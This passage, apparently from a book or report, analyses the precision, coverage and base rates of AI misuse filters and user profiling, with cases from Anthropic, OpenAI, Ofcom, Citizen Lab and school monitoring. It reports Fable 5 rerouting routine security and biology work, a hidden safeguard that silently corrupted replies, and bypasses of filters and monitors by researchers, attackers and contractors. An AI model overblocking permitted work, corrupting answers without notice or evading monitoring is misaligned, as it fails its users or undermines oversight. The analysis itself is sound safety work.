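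Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked out the actual rules that several Chinese services use to censor searches, whereas auditors of Google's box could only guess at the rules behind it. *Missing Links* (2023) covered eight platforms, including the search engine Baidu, the social network Weibo and the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing. When a platform censored a piece of text, the researchers tested parts of it until they had isolated the words responsible. They found more than 60,000 rules. Some removed every result, while others left only results from approved sources.

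These rules serve political censorship, so a search they "correctly" catch is not necessarily harmful. But they show how the breadth of a rule affects any keyword filter. Suppose a censor wants to hide calls for a politician to resign. A narrow rule that required both the politician's name and the word "resign" would allow most searches about the politician, but it would miss one that used "step down" instead. A broad rule that required only the name would catch both wordings, along with searches for the politician's age or home town.

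Citizen Lab found that Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results. Bing also restricted results to a smaller range of websites on average. As with China's keyword minimum for chatbots, the length of the list was a poor guide to how much it blocked.

A company can write a few broad rules more quickly than thousands of narrow ones, and the broad rules are less likely to miss a reworded search. They work well for triggering a helpline box, but using equally broad rules to remove results would hide a lot of harmless information.

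### What the UK regulator expects

In the United Kingdom, search warnings are no longer left entirely to the companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has set out measures for search services in codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. The code on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Its measures on warnings and crisis information apply to large general search services, such as Google, and cover two kinds of search:

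| Search | What the service should show |
|---|---|
| Wording that clearly suggests the user is looking for child sexual abuse material | A prominent warning that the material is illegal, with links to help for people who want to avoid offending |
| General questions about suicide, or requests for practical information about methods | Prominent crisis information, including a helpline and a link to further support |

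A separate code on protecting children, in force since July 2025, extends crisis information to searches about self-harm and eating disorders. A company that follows the codes counts as meeting the legal duties they cover. It may choose other measures instead, but it must be able to show that they meet those duties.

Ofcom's measure on suicide covers requests about particular methods as well as general questions. A filter like the one Haim and colleagues tested in the United States in 2019 would have trouble meeting it, because the box usually disappeared when a search named a drug. Ofcom lets companies choose their detection method and does not set a minimum display rate. A search engine could therefore show the right box but miss many of the searches it is meant for, and outsiders would discover this only by testing a varied list of phrases.

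## AI developers' figures from live traffic

Outside auditors can only send test searches, but the company that runs a filter can count how often it acts on real users' requests. The easiest figure to collect is the flag rate, the share of all requests that the filter flags, because nobody has to decide which flags were right. Most of the live figures Anthropic has published are flag rates.

A flag rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose that a million requests include 100 harmful ones and that two filters each flag 500 requests, a rate of 0.05%. One filter catches all 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 400 harmless ones, while the other flags only harmless requests. The low rate means that neither filter can raise more than 500 false alarms, but we can't tell from it how many harmful requests each one missed.

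### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

According to Anthropic, the first Constitutional Classifiers, which checked requests and answers separately, raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38% and its computing costs by 23.7%. NeuronFeed, a technology site, reports that the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could have been close to zero or well above 0.38%.

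Cunningham and colleagues tested the next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a "shadow deployment", in which a filter scores real requests but does not act on them. The filter flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

Anthropic's summary describes 0.38% and 0.05% as refusal rates on harmless queries, while the paper describes them as rates on production traffic, which includes any harmful requests that users sent. A rate on all traffic measures only how often requests were flagged. To measure a false-positive rate, someone would have had to check that the flagged queries were harmless.

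In the shadow deployment, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the fine-tuned classifier. That is about 55,000 of every million exchanges, of which the full system flagged about 500. If the system had blocked every exchange the probe sent on, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

Precision could still be very low. This filter is meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If ten exchanges in a million were real attempts, at most ten of the 500 flags would be correct, a precision of at most 2%.

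Anthropic calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. The paper's own comparison is less dramatic, because it gives the older design a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic:

| System | Computing cost, relative to older design | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
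| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe (final version) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the final version refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The big improvement was in the amount of computation needed. If the older design added 23.7% to computation, 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

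The last column comes from recruited testers, not from live traffic. They found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts, so the estimate is based on a single case. It also measures how hard the filter is to break, not the share of harmful requests it catches.

The 5.5% figure would be a poor standard for judging OpenAI's two-stage monitoring of biology conversations. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, OpenAI's first stage detects the topic rather than attempts to get around safeguards, so the share of conversations it passes to the second stage would mostly depend on how many people discuss biology.

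### The launch of Claude Fable 5

The weapons filter was narrow, and few users would have noticed it. Anthropic chose a much broader filter for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous. Its earlier filters had blocked only a small group of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because newer models could help with real research and it was worried about well-resourced attackers.

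Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some accounts confused what this figure measured. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* applied it to greetings in its headline, but the figure covered flags of every kind. The article did report complaints from users whose first message had triggered a fallback.

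The 5% is a share of sessions, so it is not comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++. If every session contained 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, about 4.9% of sessions would have at least one fallback. A session with one fallback also counts the same as a session with 20.

An average over all users can hide a filter that makes the model useless for some of them. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and every one fell back to Opus 4.8, the overall fallback rate could still be below 5%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that legitimate scientific and security work might be rerouted.

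Security researchers soon complained. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work, including incident response, detection and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be recognising the subject of cybersecurity instead of malicious intent. Schwarz found the same flaw in probes trained without matched pairs. Lee was describing only his own initial testing, which does not show how common the problem was.

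AI researchers objected to a different safeguard, which interfered with requests about developing advanced AI models and gave users no notice. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research.

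Although the safeguard affected only a small percentage of traffic, it may have interfered with a large share of the affected organisations' requests. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have interfered with about 30% of their requests.

Anthropic apologised and made these fallbacks visible. In the statement that Willison quoted, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing for its limits. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might now see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers.

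### The safety margin

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone after the US government applied export controls to it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

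The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to cyber misuse in general. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not say how much more often. The "less than 5% of sessions" figure dates from the June launch, so it does not include these extra false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some of Fable 5's false alarms as part of a safety margin. A classifier's score is only an estimate, so if the company set the threshold exactly where requests become dangerous, some dangerous requests would score just below it and get through.

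Anthropic later explained the cybersecurity filter by dividing requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware, ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until better controls can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
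| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, although the safety margin catches some |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks move the boundary only slightly, so the attacker gets an answer that the filter would normally block but that is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic put the Amazon researchers' technique in this group and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

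A deliberate margin makes precision harder to define. Suppose that of 100 flagged requests, 5 are prohibited, 15 are high-risk dual-use, 40 are low-risk dual-use and 40 are benign. Precision is 5% if only prohibited requests count as harmful, 20% if high-risk requests count too, and 60% if all dual-use requests count. Under Anthropic's definitions, Lee's incident response work is benign, so those fallbacks were false alarms.

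Anthropic defends such a broad filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone. For biology, it estimated that a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In the meantime, people with legitimate work in the blocked fields had to use a weaker model.

### Fewer fallbacks in August and September

When Anthropic announced the retrained biology classifier on 7 August, it reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. The figure came from the company's testing, not a count of live fallbacks.

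If the test requests resembled real ones and all the newly allowed requests were harmless, at least 85% of the launch filter's biology fallbacks were false alarms, so its precision in biology was 15% at most.

A month later, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, described the 85% figure differently, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under that description, the figure cannot be used to estimate the launch filter's precision, because it leaves out requests about professional research.

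Anthropic applied the change to its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until they did, the same question could get an answer from Fable 5 in Claude's app but trigger a fallback in a hospital's system that ran on one of those services.

The September changes concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1 to intervene about 60% less often per session than the previous filter on Fable 5. In the same announcement, Anthropic described this as a 60% cut in false positives, but part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

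A change in the rules can reduce interventions without making the classifier more accurate. If 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had stopped searches for vulnerabilities, half of the 60% reduction would come from allowing those searches. An attacker's search for vulnerabilities would not count as a miss either, because the policy would allow it.

Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

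Anthropic's help pages do not give false-positive rates for individual Fable classifiers, but its billing rules allow a rough ranking. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output, explaining that its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. The list excludes cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" even though Fable can help with routine security tasks.

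### Misses and measured precision

None of Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 between June and September gives a miss rate for live traffic. In August the company checked that its retrained biology classifier still caught harmful requests, but it gave no percentage. A fall in fallbacks is an improvement only if the classifier still catches about the same share of harmful requests, and outsiders could not check this from the published figures.

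The available figures for coverage come from tests. Before the launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's individual harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Separately, Anthropic reported that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic exchanges and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The testers knew which requests were harmful because they or their software had written them.

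Nobody has such labels for live traffic. To find misses, reviewers would have to read conversations that the filter did not flag, and almost all of these are harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 80% of the harmful ones, reviewers would have to read about five million unflagged conversations to find ten misses.

Precision is much easier to measure, because reviewers only have to read the flagged cases. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, measured it at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month from teachers and students. Language models check the tools' output for problems such as risks to student safety and poor teaching. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct, and the company's analysts were spending their time on false alarms.

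MagicSchool began running each check several times and flagging an output only if it failed every run. It also chose the most suitable model for each of 21 checks and softened the criteria. After these changes, precision rose to 49% and confirmed false alarms fell by 99%. The revised checks caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures.

These checks judge answers instead of requests, but the figures support the warning about low base rates. As with Anthropic's September figure, part of the improvement may come from a changed definition, because softer criteria count fewer outputs as failures. The perfect score on extreme failures does not measure how many milder ones the checks began to miss.

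### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic partly addresses the problem of unseen misses by having the main model check every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the company has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

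The user does not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation. The assessment needs little computation because the system still has Claude's internal calculations for the whole conversation in memory. A separate classifier would have to process all the text again. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, 2026).

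On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model following written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two AI systems, not the share of human-confirmed harmful conversations that self-assessment caught.

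Self-assessment's true coverage could be quite different. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 700 are really harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones. If self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 flagged conversations, between 480 and 700 of those are harmful. It may also flag anywhere from none to all of the 300 that the stronger classifier missed. Its coverage of all 1,000 harmful conversations (the 700 plus the 300) could therefore be as low as 48% or as high as 100%. Any harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would be counted as a false positive.

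Because of how Claude was trained, its agreement with the classifier it was compared with may overstate how good its judgement is. Ifeng reports that Claude first learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A later stage of training rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier makes mistakes similar to Mythos Preview's, Claude may have learned to make them too.

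Other experiments suggest that Claude learned more than a fixed list of violations. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. Coverage also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate.

A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a filter that blocked users. In a test of blocking attacks as they happened, self-assessment reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages triggered it and try different ones.

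Anthropic therefore uses the assessments after the fact. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Attackers get no sign that a message has been flagged, so they cannot use the flags to improve their wording. However, Claude may already have given them what they wanted before the team reviews the account.

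The cases found through self-assessment are some of the best evidence that the other filters had missed serious misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that it uncovered large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. Ifeng's examples include more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which fraudsters win a victim's trust before stealing their money. These cases prove that the other filters missed some misuse, but the miss rate cannot be calculated without a total.

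### Traffic that the filters never checked

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the risk report Anthropic published in August.

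The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors hired and vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had weak screening. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them.

Flag rates from ordinary traffic could not have revealed the gap. The month in which Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic fell in the middle of the gap. The loss of coverage depends on how many harmful requests take the unfiltered route. If a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, but 10% of all harmful requests bypass it, it catches 85.5% overall and none of those sent by someone who knows about the route and uses it.

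Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same systems, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes.

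Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion relies on another classifier, Sonnet 5, because staff did not read the transcripts it left unflagged.

In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key. For about two weeks, they could use a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The company said that discovering the 11-month gap made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it did not know about.

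## Filters that judge the user

A filter that checks only the words of a request can't distinguish between two people who type the same request. A user profile adds information about the person, such as earlier flags, an estimated age or proof of their job. The filter can use this information to revise its estimate of how likely the request is to be harmful, or it can keep the estimate and apply a different threshold.

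### How a profile changes the decision

Suppose that someone asks an AI model to write an exploit, code that breaks into a computer through a known flaw. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and find the weak points, might ask for this, and so might a criminal. Bayes' rule combines what the service knew about the user with what the request adds:

odds of harm after reading the request = odds before reading it × *L*

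Here *L* is how many times more common this kind of request is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If *L* is 100 and the filter blocks anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, three accounts that send the same words get these results (the figures are invented):

| Account | Share of such users' requests that are harmful | Odds after reading | Probability of harm | Result |
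|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Verified penetration tester | 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 9,999 | 1% | Let through |
| New account | 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 999 | 9% | Let through |
| Account with repeated flags | 1 in 50 | 100 to 49 | 67% | Blocked |

The calculation still overestimates the tester's probability of harm, because it uses the same *L* for everyone. Penetration testers ask for exploits as part of their work. Suppose such requests make up 10% of harmful requests from any group, 0.1% of ordinary users' harmless requests and 5% of testers' harmless requests. Then *L* is 100 for ordinary users but 2 for testers, and the tester's probability of harm falls from 1% to 0.02%.

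A user's age is a reason to change the risk threshold for blocking a request, rather than the estimate of the risk. Suppose a request for a strict diet has a 5% chance of feeding an eating disorder. If the operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10% and the filter allows the request. For a 14-year-old, the operator might consider a miss 39 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 2.5% and blocks the same request.

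### Adding up flags

The simplest user profile is a count of earlier flags. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company investigates patterns of violations and may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Anthropic also summarises separate interactions and analyses the summaries together. This can reveal activity that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated campaign to influence public opinion.

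A fixed count treats heavy users unfairly. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and the service reviews any account with three flags, a harmless user's chance of a review depends mostly on how much they use the service:

| Harmless requests sent | Chance of at least three flags |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Dividing the flags by the number of requests fixes this, but then an attacker can hide a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones. Counting only the flags from a limited period is a compromise.

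The table also assumes that false alarms are independent of one another. But a nurse who often asks about overdoses may trigger the same mistake every time. Ten flags on that account may be hardly better evidence than one, yet a filter that multiplied the odds once for each flag would calculate a near-certain probability that the nurse was dangerous.

### Inferring a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The company said its model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 get extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and extreme dieting. OpenAI applies the same restrictions when the prediction is uncertain. Adults who are wrongly restricted can restore full access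 by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that an earlier version of the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, which means it correctly identified about 88% of minors. That figure doesn't measure how many adults it misclassified as minors. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors and the system misclassified 5% of adults, it would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults.

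A user can easily correct a wrong age estimate by supplying better evidence. Showing that an old flag was a mistake is harder, especially if the service never told the user about it.

### Access for verified professionals

Proof of a person's profession, by contrast, usually relaxes the filter. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how security teams can apply for models with fewer blocks. Approved teams get Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models with less restrictive classifiers, and choose among three levels of access according to their work.

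Anthropic's three access levels are called Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). Applicants have to show who they are and what they do, and the programme covers work such as incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. *Cybersécurité et IA* (LeMagIT, 2026) describes an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

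OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. In a post on bubbles.town, a security blogger describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and then applying to Anthropic's.

Biology needs verification even more, because the dangerous step is often part of the legitimate work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Researchers working on live vaccines have to grow the microbe they want to protect against.

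Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology requests. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its access scheme for Mythos's biology capabilities. The classifier on the Fable models still sent professional biology requests to a weaker model.

Fable and Mythos differ mostly in who uses them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. These scores are averages over many sciences, so they are a poor measure of the effect on a virologist, for whom the safeguards might block nearly everything.

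OpenAI's biology scheme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, according to its *Life science research special access program*. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use before it allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The form for OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lists approved uses, including vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. Applicants must also confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders who might abuse their access.

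Outsiders could better judge these schemes if they knew what share of genuine professionals each company turns away and what share of approved users later misuse the model. Neither company appears to have published these rates.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Verification happens before a person uses the model, but some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. Suppose a user asks which servers a hospital runs, what software they use, which flaws that software has, how to automate logins and how to delete the records of a visit. If each request is three times as common in harmful projects as in harmless ones and the five are independent, together they multiply the odds of harm by 243, which raises a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to 2.4%. Any one of the requests would raise it only to 0.03%. The requests are not independent, since a penetration tester might send all five,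 but reading them together still gives a filter more evidence than reading one alone.

To judge a user, someone has to keep that user's requests. Many businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic's systems checked each prompt and answer and then discarded them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic instead kept this data for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Consumer plans were unaffected because the company already kept their conversations.

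Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for the change. The most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, and a thief using a company's stolen credentials is hard to detect unless the service can compare the activity with normal traffic. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models under those terms.

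Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

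If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team retrieves and investigates. The case contains no prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review the conversations, and neither company keeps a copy once the data is in the customer's storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring itself.

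EFS does not change how the model behaves, and Anthropic does not charge for it, though customers pay for the storage. Customers also need people to handle the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to provide those people itself. Organisations have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing the form does not guarantee access.

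EFS is meant to catch attacks like one Pogorelec describes, which Anthropic documented in September. In that operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Neither Pogorelec's report nor Anthropic's announcement gives a precision or coverage figure for EFS. Each customer's security team will learn how many of its own alerts were false, but no one will automatically combine the results across customers.

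Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when the culprit is a thief, a rogue employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It makes much less sense when the customer's own management is responsible, because the alert then goes to the culprits. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible.

OpenAI has tested a slightly different design called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that it also looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without seeing the prompts or answers. The company therefore learns of a possible problem even if the customer would prefer to ignore it, but has less evidence to check whether the problem is real.

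### School monitoring in Lawrence, Kansas

For years, schools have used software to judge individual students. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans what students write and store in their school accounts and alerts staff to possible threats, self-harm and other dangers. Because the school knows whose account it is, staff can trace an alert to a particular child.

According to public records obtained by the Associated Press (2025), Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. If every other alert was justified, Gaggle's precision was a little over one-third.

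That is far better than the 4% in the earlier example, where the base rate was 0.05%. Whether it is good enough depends on what the school does next. In one case, staff called photography students to the office because Gaggle had apparently found nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the files from the students' accounts, so only students with copies elsewhere could show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors. Another student said that while she was editing a friend's college essay, Gaggle flagged it for containing the words "mental health".

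The consequences were more severe elsewhere. The Associated Press reported that police in Tennessee had arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in an online chat. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those children may have been in real danger, so the hospitalisations were not necessarily all mistakes.

Educators told the Associated Press that the technology had saved lives, but current and former students in Lawrence sued the district, arguing that the surveillance was unconstitutional. The alert records can't show how many lives the software saved or how many students in danger it missed, because they cover only what it flagged.

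### The ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025. The company's abuse detection had flagged conversations involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to contact the police.

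OpenAI banned the account for using its service to further violent activities but did not report it to the police. Its rules at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before it notified police, and it decided that the conversations did not meet that standard. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

The filter had therefore worked, as had the human review until its last decision. The ban also applied to an account rather than a person. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which it found only after the police released the attacker's name.

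In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, OpenAI said it had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company considers a threat serious enough to report. OpenAI had also brought in experts on mental health and behaviour to help with difficult cases, and it promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

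Whether the old threshold was too high depends on how many banned accounts belonged to people who never attacked anyone. If OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of the owners would go on to attack someone, reporting them all would alert the police to two future attackers and 998 other people. By Elkan's rule, this is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is more than 499 times as bad as wrongly reporting someone. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting, but they might change their minds if the police could not investigate 1,000 reports properly.

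Incident reports can't show how often these filters fail. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, outsiders usually can't tell whether the visit prevented one. If a user who was never flagged harms someone, their chat history may go unchecked. News coverage favours discovered failures with terrible results, so it can show that a type of failure happens but is poor evidence of how often.

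### Objections to user profiles

Supporters of user profiles argue that profiles add context that a request lacks. Anthropic's verification programmes, for instance, let it keep strict filters on its public models while giving some professionals access to the capabilities those filters block.

Profiling reduces users' privacy because the service must keep information about them, often including conversations about their health or work. EFS addresses this problem fairly well for large companies, which can hold the data themselves, but individuals have no equivalent. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models. A service could reduce the intrusion by storing only the number and type of flags, but reviewers would then lack the text they need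 to correct mistakes.

A profile can spread one error over many decisions. If a request filter misreads a novelist's question about poison, the novelist loses one answer. But if the misreading also raises the account's risk score, later questions face a stricter filter, which produces more flags and raises the score again. Operators can weaken this loop by letting old flags expire and excluding flags that a reviewer has dismissed. They can also reserve profiles for decisions that a person will check, although people make mistakes too, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

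**Stolen and shared accounts.** A profile describes an account's history, which may not reflect the risk posed by the person now using it. Verification makes this worse in one respect, because an account with fewer blocks is more valuable to a thief. In the example of the penetration testers, one request in 10,000 was harmful. If harmful requests from thieves made up one in every 500 requests from verified accounts, the risk would be at least 20 times as high, but the filter would still treat those accounts as low-risk. Shared family accounts are a milder version of the problem, since an age estimate may fit the parent but not the child.

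Monitoring partly addresses account theft, because a thief rarely behaves like the account's owner, and a sudden spike in activity or a change of subject can reveal the theft. Anthropic already compares unusual account activity with typical patterns, and EFS looks for stolen or leaked credentials. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users instead of trusting them permanently, which is also why verification tends to reduce their privacy.

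An independent researcher or a student may have a good reason to ask a question but no institution to vouch for them. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, which sets the rules for a related offer of free Claude subscriptions, requires the applicant to be a principal investigator, or the equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Other members of the laboratory can join only through that person. OpenAI's biology programme is narrower still, because the institution needs a service agreement.

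Supporters of verification usually argue that unverified users still have the ordinary model, and that a weaker answer is better than none. That is reasonable for a student, who can learn most biology from the weaker model, but less satisfying for a security researcher who works alone and competes with criminals who ignore the rules. Schemes that accept individuals, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, exclude fewer people but give the company less evidence about what each applicant will do.

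Credentials also don't prove good intentions. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme could have a doctorate, a laboratory and a respectable employer, and would pass many checks that an honest amateur would fail.
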